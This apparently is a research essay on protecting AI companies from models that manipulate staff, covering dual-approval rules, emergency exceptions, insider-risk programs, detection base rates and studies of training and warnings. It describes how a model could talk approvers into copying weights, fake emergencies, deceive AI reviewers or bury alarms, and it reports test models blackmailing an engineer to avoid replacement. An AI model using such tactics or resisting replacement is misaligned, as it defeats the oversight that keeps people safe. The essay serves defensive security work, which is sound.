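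He also expected shirking, since people often make less effort when they think someone else will deal with a problem. If nobody else seems worried, they may conclude that nothing is wrong. His remaining concern was overconfidence, because an organization that feels well protected may take risks it would otherwise avoid, and so lose the extra safety.

Bunn replied that these effects are possible but that there was no public data on how strong they are. He showed that the result of Sagan's illustration of shirking depends heavily on one assumption. Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75 percent effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are completely useless. Bunn found it more plausible that each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by a percentage of what is left. The table gives the whole force's chance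 of success under Sagan's assumption and two of Bunn's alternatives.

| Number of guards | Each loses 15 percentage points per added guard | Each loses 15 percent per added guard | Each loses 5 percent per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in all three cases, even under Sagan's harsh assumption. The cases differ on whether adding more guards after that helps. If reviewers of AI companies' access requests behaved like these guards, two would be better than one, but a company that added another approver after every scare might eventually get less checking.

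Bunn also gave reasons why each guard might do better in a larger force. Guards at some American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if the force were larger. A single traitor could ruin a force of five facing three attackers but would matter much less in a force of 20. And a site with too few guards can't use a two-person rule.

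Other experts questioned how far the comparison with engineering applies. Ghaffarzadegan reports that Apostolakis doubted whether an extra guard counts as redundancy, because each guard may be unable to do the job alone, and that Yellman thought Sagan had overstated the pitfalls. Carroll considered the false sense of safety the most important problem.

Ghaffarzadegan then built a computer simulation of a security force whose managers keep hiring guards until they feel safe. When supervisory capacity stayed the same, security improved at first, then fell as infiltrators became more common and managers responded by hiring more guards. Shirking made the decline worse. Overconfidence didn't cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but it contains no data from real guard forces, and the decline follows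 from assuming that supervision doesn't grow with the force. An AI company can avoid that particular problem by expanding its vetting and supervision before it adds approvers.

Sagan's worry about infiltrators applies much less to a required second approver than to an extra guard. A new guard gets a weapon and a way into the site, so a bad one creates a new danger. A second approver who must agree to an action but can't perform it adds little danger of that kind, because even a bad one leaves the company about as safe as it would be with one approver. This advantage disappears if the company also gives the approver access to the weights, or adds them to a list from which any two people can approve the action.

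Shirking is a more serious problem for approvers, and it can happen in good faith. The engineer may be less careful because a colleague will check the request, while the colleague assumes the engineer wouldn't have sent it unless it was safe.

### Experiments on dual approval

Some of the experimental evidence comes from research on bribery, where requiring two people to decide together is called the four-eyes principle and is often recommended as a measure against corruption. Schickora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* tested it in a standard laboratory corruption game and found that requiring two people made corrupt behavior more common. The study also recorded the messages that team members exchanged, to examine how they reached their decisions.

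The result is a reason not to assume that two people will encourage each other to act on their consciences, since they may also help each other find excuses. It applies most directly when both have something to gain, such as when an AI offers to pay both approvers. It is weaker evidence about deception, because an approver who believes a lie has no corrupt deal to discuss.

*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) instead required two people on the side offering the bribe to decide together. This had no effect on bribes in a one-round game but reduced them when the game was repeated. So the effect of a second person can depend on whether the participants will meet again, and an approval system that works among long-term colleagues might not work between strangers. Neither experiment involved an AI persuader, a trained security engineer or an action that could cause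 serious harm.

A company could test its reviewers by occasionally submitting a harmless request with a serious flaw, such as a forged justification, and counting how often the second person approved it after the first had. If an AI had a 5 percent chance of persuading the first person, and the second approved 30 percent of such requests, the combined risk would be 1.5 percent, compared with 0.25 percent if each person independently had a 5 percent chance of being persuaded. The test would capture some of the effects of trust and haste, which are hard to estimate in advance.

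Bunn proposed settling the argument about guards in a similar way, with data from mock attacks on nuclear sites. He wanted people outside the guard force to design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to look hard for evidence that they are shirking. He also warned that guards know when a mock attack is happening, which makes them more alert than usual. AI companies could partly avoid this problem by mixing the flawed requests with ordinary ones.

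### Rank and routine

A junior engineer may find it hard to refuse a request from the head of research, especially if the head seems sincere. An AI that had persuaded the head might not need to approach the engineer at all, because the head would sincerely argue for the request and would also have the authority to decide on the engineer's next promotion.

The US Navy's procedures for launching missiles from submarines, as described in a 1987 Brookings Institution study, limited the influence of rank by excluding the commanding officer from verifying launch orders. In Pedersen's summary, the crew heard an announcement that the submarine had received a launch order, and two teams of officers verified it. Crew members who had no part in the launch sequence held the launch keys until then. A mistaken or unstable captain would have needed the cooperation of many people, including some whose job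 was to check the order.

An AI company could similarly choose reviewers from outside the requester's chain of command and have each record a decision before learning the other's. A reviewer should be able to refuse in one sentence, such as "I don't understand why this is necessary." If the rules required reviewers to give a convincing counterargument, the system would favor whoever argued best, which might well be the AI.

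Routine weakens dual control more slowly. Banks traditionally used two keys for a safe-deposit box, one held by the customer and one by the bank. In 1904, according to Pedersen, a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants often handled both keys while the customer was out of sight, which meant one person was opening the box. The committee blamed the attendants' "extreme courtesy" or the customers' laziness.

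Computer systems encourage the same habit. A reviewer who approves 40 harmless requests a day will probably give the forty-first very little thought, and an AI that can see the queue could time its request for late on a Friday. The company can help by requiring two people only for requests that could do severe damage. It can also ask reviewers to write down what the action will do and what could go wrong. They need to write this themselves, because a reviewer who gets a colleague or a chatbot to do it hasn't really reviewed the request.

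### Emergencies

Any two-person rule needs an exception for emergencies, and an AI could try to convince people that there is an emergency. The U.S. Air Force allows people to depart from the rule when there is an immediate threat to someone's safety or to the security of a weapon. War exercises don't count as emergencies, and a unit that departs from the rule must report it to its safety office afterward. The report can expose a false emergency, but it comes too late to prevent the damage.

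The Department of Defense protects better against false emergencies because some of its rules have no emergency exception. A crew may break many safety rules to get a weapon away from a fire, but even in an emergency nobody may fire or drop one on a target without a valid, authenticated order. The exception therefore covers actions that protect the weapon but not unauthorized use, the disaster the rules exist to prevent.

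An AI company could apply the same distinction by letting one person shut down a model in an emergency but always requiring two people to copy its weights. An employee who received an urgent message saying that the weights must go to a backup site within ten minutes would then have reason to shut the server down and wait, because copying the weights would still require a second person.

Requiring two people to agree on a shutdown would make it easier for an AI to block one. If an AI had a 5 percent chance of talking any one person into refusing, it would have nearly a 10 percent chance of blocking a shutdown that needed two people's consent. There should be limits on what one person can stop alone, though, because an AI might try to get someone to switch off the monitoring instead of the model. Turning off a safeguard should need two people, even when the person asking describes it as a shutdown.

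### An AI as the second reviewer

Companies may be tempted to use an AI system as the second reviewer. It can read thousands of lines of code without getting tired, has no promotion at stake, and is available at any hour. It may well catch ordinary mistakes better than a busy colleague would.

An AI model is a poor choice for the second approver in a two-person rule against AI manipulation, particularly if the company uses copies of one model both to write the code and to review it. The copies have the same training and may have the same hidden goal. Even if neither has a harmful goal, an error that one copy makes may look correct to the other. Nearly all of one copy's failures could also occur in the other, so two approvals would give little more protection than one.

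Using a model from another developer helps, but it doesn't make the two models independent, because different companies' models may be trained on similar data and be vulnerable to similar tricks. An attacker could also write to the reviewer directly, as the Mythos 5 agent did in July 2026 with a maintainer's AI assistant. As the agent's fake engineer shows, a system that counts approvals from accounts without checking who controls them may have no human reviewers at all.

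An AI reviewer is safer if it can stop a request but can't approve one. The company would still need two people to agree, and the AI would add a third check that might catch something they had missed. If the AI blocked a harmless request, the result would usually be a delay. People should decide for themselves before they see the AI's opinion, because a reviewer who has just read that the AI found no problems may not look hard for one.

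## Insider-risk programs and the detection of manipulated staff

If an AI persuades both of the people who must approve a request, the records will show two proper approvals and no sign of manipulation. To detect the manipulation, an organization has to look at how its people behave over weeks or months. Large organizations do this through insider-risk programs, which combine vetting, monitoring, reporting and response to prevent harm by people with authorized access. Organizations developed these programs mainly to catch spies, thieves and leakers, and a manipulated employee may not behave like any of them.

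### From a signal to a response

An insider-risk program collects signals from several sources. Computers record who logged in, which files they opened and how much data they moved. Coworkers and managers report behavior that worries them, and the personnel department knows who has just had a bad review. Most signals have an ordinary explanation, so a central team, often called a hub, combines them and decides whether they justify an inquiry.

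Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks for access to a backup server at 11 p.m. on a Sunday, and the access system flags the request because of the hour. An analyst in the hub finds that the engineer isn't on the schedule for backups, and that two weeks earlier a colleague reported that the engineer had stopped bringing his work to team reviews. The analyst asks the engineer's manager, who may explain that the engineer is covering for someone on leave. If nobody can explain the request, the hub opens an inquiry, interviews the engineer and reads the relevant records. It might then correct his permissions, suspend his access, call the police or close the case.

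At an AI company, if the engineer says that the company's model suggested the request, the hub should also save the model's conversations with him and check whether it has suggested the same thing to anyone else. Otherwise the company may spend a week correcting one engineer while the model makes the same suggestion to ten others.

### The American system since 2011

After the Army intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning leaked a large number of classified files, Executive Order 13587, issued in October 2011, required US federal agencies to set up programs to detect and prevent insider threats to classified information. A national task force issued 26 minimum standards the following year. Agencies must, for instance, monitor what users do on every classified network, teach cleared employees to recognize and report warning signs, and train the program's own staff in privacy law. The official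 definition of an insider threat covers people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so it can already include someone whom an AI has deceived.

The Energy Department set up its insider-risk program in 2014. *Nuclear Security* (2023), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, describes how the program should work. Working groups at each of the eight nuclear weapons sites gather local information and share it with a central Analysis and Referral Center. The center combines this with information from security, personnel, computer and counterintelligence staff, and refers suspicious cases to whoever should deal with them.

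More than eight years later, the department still had not met seven of the 26 standards. It did not monitor all its classified networks and did not know how many of them were stand-alone. It could not confirm that everyone had taken the required training, and the program's last annual report was for 2017. Outside and internal reviewers had made about 50 findings and recommendations since 2015. NASA had agreed to provide technical help until 2025 but ended the agreement early after the department made too little progress.

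GAO traced the trouble partly to divided responsibility. The senior official in charge of the program worked in the security office, while the center belonged to counterintelligence, which reports separately to the secretary of energy. The department also had not worked out what staff and money the program needed. It agreed with GAO's recommendations. An AI company could easily make the same mistake, since its security team would have the access logs, its personnel department would have the complaints, and its researchers would have the records of what the model said. Each set of records might contain only slight evidence that an employee had been manipulated.

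The department reported about 250 incidents in 2017 and considered about 100 of them serious. Most were unintentional, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system. A hub that deals mainly with carelessness will probably treat a lapse that an AI encouraged as another careless mistake, because the two look the same from outside. Asking after every serious mistake whether an AI system had suggested the step would take little effort. If five people named the same model, that would be a much stronger warning than any one of their mistakes.

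### Signs that spies leave

In *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams compared ten spies with seven cases of insiders at nuclear and radiological sites. Money motivated seven of the spies and the insiders in five of the nuclear cases. Most of the spies volunteered, sometimes after an upheaval such as a divorce. Glenn Souther, a US Navy photographer who spied for the Soviet Union, came to work at odd hours, gave friends expensive presents and praised communism to a girlfriend. None of his colleagues reported him, and investigators discounted a report from his ex-wife in 1982. He defected after an interview in 1986 alerted him to the investigators' suspicions.

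Camp and Williams chose the spies to illustrate a range of lessons, so these counts are not reliable rates. They do suggest which clues would be missing if an AI had deceived someone. A deceived engineer has no unexplained money and no reason to come in at night. Seven of the ten spies took information they handled in their normal work, and a manipulated engineer could do harm the same way without any unusual entry in the logs. The three spies who tried to widen their access drew attention by doing so, which is more encouraging because an AI that seeks a person's help will often be trying to widen that person's access or its own.

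Upheavals in private life may matter more when the manipulator is an AI. An employee could tell a workplace assistant about a divorce weeks before their manager finds out, and their messages would reveal when they were lonely or distracted. Managers therefore have reason to check on employees at such times, even those whose loyalty they don't doubt.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, write that specialists are still struggling to find reliable predictors of insider risk in people. Martin knows the field from experience, having run the British government's authority on protective security. Any list of signs that an AI has manipulated someone would be even less tested. It might include asking to turn off logging, requesting access in the model's wording, or no longer discussing the model's advice with colleagues. But people do all these things for innocent reasons, and long conversations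 with a model don't indicate manipulation in a company where everyone has them.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when the people it looks for are rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary agency that gives polygraph tests to 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The example assumes a test more accurate than the evidence on real polygraphs supports. If the agency sets the test to catch most of the spies, eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail. If it sets the test to reduce false alarms, only two spies and 39 loyal employees fail.

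The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. Any agency that used it anyway should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The polygraph is also weak at detecting manipulation because a deceived employee is not lying. An engineer who believes that the security team approved a transfer can sincerely deny any wrongdoing.

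The same arithmetic applies to any other detector. Suppose an AI laboratory has 2,000 staff, two of whom are acting under an AI's influence. Its program performs excellently, detecting 80 percent of such people and wrongly flagging only 1 percent of everyone else. On average, it would produce 1.6 true alarms and about 20 false ones, and it would have a 36 percent chance of missing at least one of the two.

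If *π* is the share of staff who are compromised, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

*dπ* / (*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

At this laboratory, about 7 percent of alarms point to someone who has been manipulated. Detecting every manipulated person would raise that share only to 9 percent, because nearly all the alarms come from the 1,998 other people. The table shows the effects of other changes.

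| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen all 2,000 staff once | 1.6 | 20 | 7% |
| Cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent | 1.6 | 2 | 44% |
| Give everyone flagged an independent second check of the same quality | 1.3 | 0.2 | 86% |
| Screen only 32 people with critical access, if both compromised staff are among them | 1.6 | 0.3 | 84% |
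| Screen only those 32, if they are no likelier than others to be compromised | 0.03 | 0.3 | 7% |

Concentrating on people with critical access therefore helps a lot if an AI targets them, as an AI that wanted a model's weights probably would. It doesn't improve the odds if the AI wins over people at random. Even then, the program would raise a false alarm only about once every three screenings, and a small team could investigate each one properly. Screening all 2,000 staff every month would flag about 227 innocent people at least once in a year, assuming each month's errors were independent.

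The second check in the table looks so effective because its errors are different from those of the first. In practice, checks often have the same errors, since an engineer with a deadline may work late, skip meetings and press for quick access, and so look suspicious to everyone who checks. The National Research Council pointed out that doctors can follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph.

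An AI company may be better able to investigate suspected manipulation than counterintelligence officers, who rarely get to read everything a foreign recruiter said to a suspected spy. The company can keep complete records of what its model told each employee, but those records would not help if the employee had been talking to another company's AI on a personal phone.

### The recorder at OpenAI

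In the most prominent recent insider case at an AI company, an engineer is accused of spying on his employer, and nobody has alleged that an AI influenced him. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a hidden recorder on September 30, 2026. According to the criminal complaint, someone had concealed it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. On October 9, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, who is charged with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. The charge has not been proven, and the complaint gives no reason why he might have wanted the recordings. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

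The investigators worked backward from the device. Security footage showed the engineer near the room half a dozen times in September, though he was not authorized to use it. According to the complaint, he had also repeatedly used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI then installed a camera, which filmed him checking behind the television.

Before anyone found the recorder, the footage and the searches would have meant very little, since office workers walk past conference rooms and look up calendars all the time. Such records are much more useful for explaining a known incident than for predicting one. A manipulated employee may leave no such device to find, so investigators might never have reason to check the records.

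OpenAI said it had used its own models to understand the device and trace it to the employee. That makes sense when the suspect is human, but if the suspect were one of the models, the company would need investigators and software that the model could not influence. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another's outputs. The hub's staff should also read a random sample of the cases the software dismissed, because a model could protect its influence over someone just by ranking that person's alarm near the bottom.

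DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report that researchers saw the case as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls have a big advantage over detection because they work even when nobody knows who has been bribed, deceived or persuaded.

### Rules and reports on insiders

Anthropic acknowledged in a February 2026 risk report that ASL-3, the security standard behind its two-party controls, does not cover sophisticated insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes this admission and reviews what the law requires of AI companies.

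Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must protect against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models", according to Delaney and colleagues. This covers a model that steals its own weights. An employee whom a model has persuaded to copy the weights would presumably also count as an insider threat, though the quoted phrase doesn't mention this case. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to publish their approach to catastrophic risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight, but neither law sets a minimum standard for that approach.

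The US executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mentions insider risk only once. It calls for a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to certain powerful models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, under conditions that would include protections against insider risk. The order doesn't require AI companies to run insider-risk programs for their own staff.

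Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report to regulators on internal use at least every three months, and sooner if a model or its safeguards change significantly. One part of the report would cover misbehavior by AI systems, and the other would cover insiders, including how the company vets them, how many it has flagged and how many have each level of access. The insider part would also cover whether employees learn to recognize social engineering and coercion, and whether they can confidentially report attempts to manipulate or coerce them. This part would go into a confidential annex, because the details could help someone get around the safeguards.

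Information about the danger of manipulated staff is split between the two parts. The model's ability to persuade people belongs in the part on AI systems, while staff training and the reporting channel belong in the annex. A regulator who wanted to know whether a model could talk an engineer into copying its weights would have to combine information from both. It would be simpler for companies to report in one place how often their models had asked staff for wider access, secrecy or exceptions to a rule, and how the staff responded.

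Delaney and colleagues also count a low number of flagged people as some evidence of safety, provided that vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong. The Energy Department's experience suggests that a program's staff must also know how many networks they should be monitoring. If they don't, they could easily report a low number because they aren't monitoring all of them.

### The AI as insider and the employee it influences

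People who write about AI and insider risk often treat the AI itself as the insider. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum by Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argue that the US government should do the same with models in sensitive roles. Such a model has authorized access to secrets and networks, and could leak, sabotage or steal as a person could. Most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not apply to it. The memorandum recommends testing models under hostile conditions, monitoring them continuously and limiting the harm they could do if they evaded both.

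Martin and Mercer had made a similar argument the year before, suggesting that most of the basic ways of managing people with access carry over to AI. Access controls and automated monitoring apply to both, for example, and decommissioning a model takes the place of disciplining an employee. They thought an AI was unlikely to turn hostile just because its owner was about to decommission it. Within months, models in Anthropic's tests blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The scenario was contrived, but security planners can no longer rely on the assumption that a model won't turn hostile when faced with decommissioning.

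An employee under an AI's influence is a different problem, because a person carries out the harmful act with their own permissions.

| | AI as insider | Employee under an AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| What the access logs show | An action by the model's account | An ordinary action by an authorized person |
| Most useful evidence | The model's commands | The conversations that led up to the action |
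| Quickest way to stop it | Cut off the model's access | Pause the person's access and their contact with the model |
| Likely mistake | Treating sabotage as a software bug | Treating a deceived person as careless or disloyal |

The two problems can also occur together. In an example from Martin and Mercer, an AI asks a systems manager for wider access, claiming it needs this to do its work. If the manager agrees, the AI becomes a more dangerous insider. Monitoring only the model's commands would reveal nothing until afterward, and monitoring only employees would show a manager doing a normal part of the job, so the hub has to connect the conversation with the change in permissions.

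When assessing the safety of an AI agent, it is easy to overlook its influence on employees. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code. They assumed that the agent might be misaligned and tried to show that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months was below 1 in 10,000. When they compared their draft with insider-risk guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, they were surprised to find that they had not considered that the AI might have a malign influence on the company's employees.

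One exercise about an invented company can't show how common this omission is. But the team noticed it only when consulting guidance about people, even though they were specifically considering an AI that schemes against its users. This fits Martin and Mercer's complaint that AI experts mostly don't think about insider risk and personnel security specialists mostly don't think about AI.

### Employees who agree with the AI

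An insider-risk program has as much trouble as a reliability program with an employee who sincerely comes to agree with the AI. For example, an engineer might believe that the company's model suffers during certain safety tests. She has no debts or grievances, and nobody has threatened her. She may be right, since philosophers and scientists disagree about whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. The model would benefit if people believed her, but that doesn't settle whether it suffers, just as a patient's pain may be real even though the patient benefits from convincing a doctor of it.

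The program therefore can't judge her by her conclusion, but it can examine how she reached it. The conversation records would show whether the model told her anything false, and whether it urged her to keep their talks private or avoid certain colleagues. An interviewer could ask her for the best argument against her view and what would change her mind. Barrett and colleagues propose something similar for people who approve AI systems, who would have to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the case for their decision, not just repeat it. They designed tests for this but have not tried them out. She could also take a few weeks away from the model and discuss the matter with someone who disagrees.

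None of this would be conclusive. A skilled manipulator could use only true statements and leave out the awkward ones, so the records would look like a good argument. Some honest people can't defend their views well in an interview. The company also has a stake in the outcome, because the tests may be cheap and useful, and its investigators might call any inconvenient opinion manipulation. Someone with no stake in the product should decide whether manipulation occurred.

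A company often doesn't need to decide whether a model manipulated an employee, because it can respond to what she does. If she asks for a pause in tests on the model, managers can consider the request using evidence that does not come from the model. If she secretly changes the test results or copies the weights to rescue the model, the company should cut off her access, even if her concern about the model's welfare turns out to be justified. She is less likely to act alone if she can take her concern to a committee with the power to change the tests. Several people would then consider the model's argument instead of one.

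An insider-risk program would have the most trouble noticing a manipulated employee who never broke a rule. If she graded a model's test results, she might start giving the model the benefit of the doubt whenever a result was ambiguous. Interviews and access logs wouldn't reveal this, but the company might detect it by having a colleague regrade a random sample of her results without seeing her grades, to check whether she had become more lenient than other reviewers. This check would fail if the whole team had become more lenient, so people outside the team should do some of the regrading.

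### The resignations of autumn 2026

Several public resignations can be used to test whether an insider-risk program could recognize honest dissent. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed (Digital Market Reports, 2026). On October 8, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio publicly urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies.

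A crude detector would probably have flagged both men because they held alarming beliefs, had lost faith in their employers and criticized them publicly. But their beliefs were not unusual among their colleagues. The same newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. A program that treated such views as a sign of manipulation would have to investigate some of the people responsible for making the models safe.

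Questions about conduct work better. Coxon and Robinson stated their reasons publicly, so anyone could dispute them, and they gave up their access instead of misusing it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that an AI manipulated either of them. Bengio tried to influence people with critical access, but his appeal was public and signed, and its readers could weigh it against other advice.

A security team should not judge advice only by who benefits from it. A misaligned AI might benefit if cautious people left, because those who remained would object less, but it could equally benefit if they stayed and improved the company's reputation. By that standard, Bengio's advice would look suspicious, and so would almost any other advice. The departures still matter to a security team because the company loses some of the people most likely to notice that a colleague or a model is behaving strangely.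 The company should ask them what they noticed before they go.

Whistleblowers are harder to classify than people who resign, because they sometimes copy documents without permission, as spies do. What they take and where they send it can help distinguish them from spies. An employee who gives a regulator an internal safety report may be exposing a danger, but no regulator needs an employee to put a model's weights on a private server. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An insider-risk team should not be able to identify its users.

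A model might also be the source of a whistleblower's evidence. Pistillo and colleagues list covert whistleblowing by AI models among the behaviors researchers have observed in tests. If an employee took a model's evidence to a regulator, the company would be tempted to dismiss the employee as a victim of manipulation. The company should investigate separately whether the allegation is true and how the model behaved, because an AI can manipulate someone into reporting a real crime.

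### Privacy, labor and trust

Reading employees' conversations with an AI is a serious intrusion. People tell these systems about their health, their marriages and their plans to find another job. A company that stores and searches all these conversations also creates records that a blackmailer could use. The company could reduce the intrusion by having software search only the model's messages for requests for access or secrecy. An investigator would read more only for a stated reason and with permission from someone outside the insider-risk team, and the company would delete old records on a fixed schedule.

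This is only a partial answer, because a model's replies often repeat what the person has said. Privacy rules can also lapse without anyone noticing. At the time of GAO's audit, the Energy Department had no formal program to train its insider-threat staff in privacy and civil liberties, although the minimum standards required one. Some sites held regular briefings, while others relied on whatever the central office offered.

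Employees may also fear that managers will use the program against union organizers or critics, or that a false alarm will damage their careers. The National Research Council warned that screening could force agencies to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal people. The company can limit the program in writing to specific harms, keep its files out of decisions about pay and promotion, let employees answer the evidence with a representative present, and have an outside body review what the hub has done. If management won't accept such limits, employees have good reason to object, and the company should rely more on restricting access and requiring two people for dangerous actions, since neither measure involves judging a colleague's state of mind.

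The most practical objection is that people who feel watched stop telling the security team things, and a program could easily lose more information this way than its software gains. Camp and Williams found a strong reporting culture in only three of their ten spy cases, and two of those three ended well for the investigators. None of the seven nuclear cases had one. The samples are small, but the pattern is consistent with the failures in the nuclear reliability programs, where people saw warning signs and kept quiet.

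An AI company can get around employees' reluctance to report each other by asking them to report the model instead, an option a counterintelligence service lacks. It is much easier to write "the assistant told me to skip the review" than to report that a friend is acting strangely, and the employee who writes it is recorded as a witness or a possible victim. Banks also treat customers as possible victims when they call about a suspicious payment. A bank may delay the payment even if the customer insists it is genuine and defends the person defrauding them. An AI company can likewise hold a request for server access until the next morning without deciding whether the engineer is disloyal, deceived or working late.

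## Training, identity checks and limits on contact

Delaying a payment can protect even a customer who believes the fraudster, whereas training and warnings help only if the person notices that something is wrong or at least becomes more careful. Teaching employees to spot deception is a multibillion-dollar industry, but the largest trials suggest that this training achieves little.

### Field trials of phishing training

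Most of the evidence concerns phishing, in which an attacker sends fake messages to get people to click a link, open a file or give away a password. Many employers send staff harmless imitations and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed a trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, presented in May 2025. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees received one imitation a month.

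The medical center randomly divided its staff into five groups. In four of them, people who clicked a link in a simulated phishing email saw a training page. The page was either general or about the email that had fooled them, and either plain text or a series of questions. The control group saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked the link in a message about their Outlook password, but about 31 percent clicked the link in one about the vacation policy. Staff who had just completed the mandatory annual security course clicked about as often as those who were overdue for it.

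Employees spent less than ten seconds on the training pages in more than half of their visits, and completed only 24 percent of the sessions. Those who completed an interactive session had 19 percent lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who received one but did not finish it. They may have been more conscientious to begin with, although people who finished the text version showed no such advantage.

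An organization with only 32 people to protect could talk to each of them in person, which might overcome the inattention, but an attacker could still keep trying. About 10 percent of the medical center's staff clicked in the first month, but 56 percent had clicked at least once by the eighth, including hundreds who had avoided all seven earlier emails. If each of the 32 people had a 10 percent chance of clicking on a given email, the typical rate in the trial, the chance that at least one would click would be about 97 percent. Training as effective as the medical center's would lower that to about 94 percent.

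*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues with 14,000 employees of one company, had worse results. In the half assigned to training, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a modest benefit. But according to Ho and colleagues, emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well, so the benefit may have come from the reminder. The follow-up also identified the training as a possible cause of overconfidence.

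*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more encouraging, reporting that regular simulated phishing emails with immediate feedback reduced susceptibility by 52 percent within six to eight months. More than a third of employees still fell for at least one email. New employees made up less than 10 percent of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of successful attacks during onboarding periods. This is a good reason to delay giving newcomers critical access.

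All these programs teach people to recognize messages from impostors. An AI assistant that the company installed sends messages from its own genuine account, so an engineer trained to check the sender's address would find nothing wrong.

### Labels and warnings

Labeling text as AI-written seems to do little to weaken its influence. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model wrote the message, others read that a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label. Of those who saw a label, 92 percent believed it. The messages shifted support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference.

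The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages and described the AI as an expert, so readers had little reason to discount what it wrote. Labels can work better on pictures. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that they reduced belief in the implied claims of AI-generated images by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a fake photograph is worthless as evidence, while an argument may be good whoever wrote it. A laboratory engineer would learn even less from a label, having already known that the assistant is an AI.

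Telling people about the AI's motives has had mixed results. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked readers to choose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that was secretly promoting a random fifth of the catalog. Readers picked a promoted book 61.2 percent of the time. With "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, the figure was 55.5 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The participants may not have minded the promotion, since they were getting a free book either way.

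A warning was much more effective in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a few sentences explaining that AI models can have motives beyond providing accurate information and may present only one side. They then talked with a model that was trying to change their political views. The warning roughly halved how much their views changed. Also telling participants which way the model would argue had no detectable further benefit.

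A warning would be well worth having if halving the change in people's opinions also halved their chance of doing something forbidden. At the earlier rate of 1 in 500 per person, it would reduce the chance that at least one of 32 people gives in from about 6 percent to about 3 percent. Nobody has tested whether warnings have this effect on people's actions. The participants also saw the warning only once, just before a short conversation, while an employee might see it every morning for a year and soon stop reading it.

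### Alerts during a conversation and practice beforehand

Alerts that appear during the conversation may help more. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested its interface on 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. The interface tagged manipulative messages, highlighted the relevant words and explained the chatbot's possible aim. People who used the interface shifted 78 percent less toward the chatbot's objective than people who didn't.

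That is a surprisingly large effect, given that Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent link between how often a model used manipulative tactics and how well it persuaded. The effect may be large because the alerts made people distrust the chatbot as a whole. Participants who saw the alerts rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable, and its advice as more biased.

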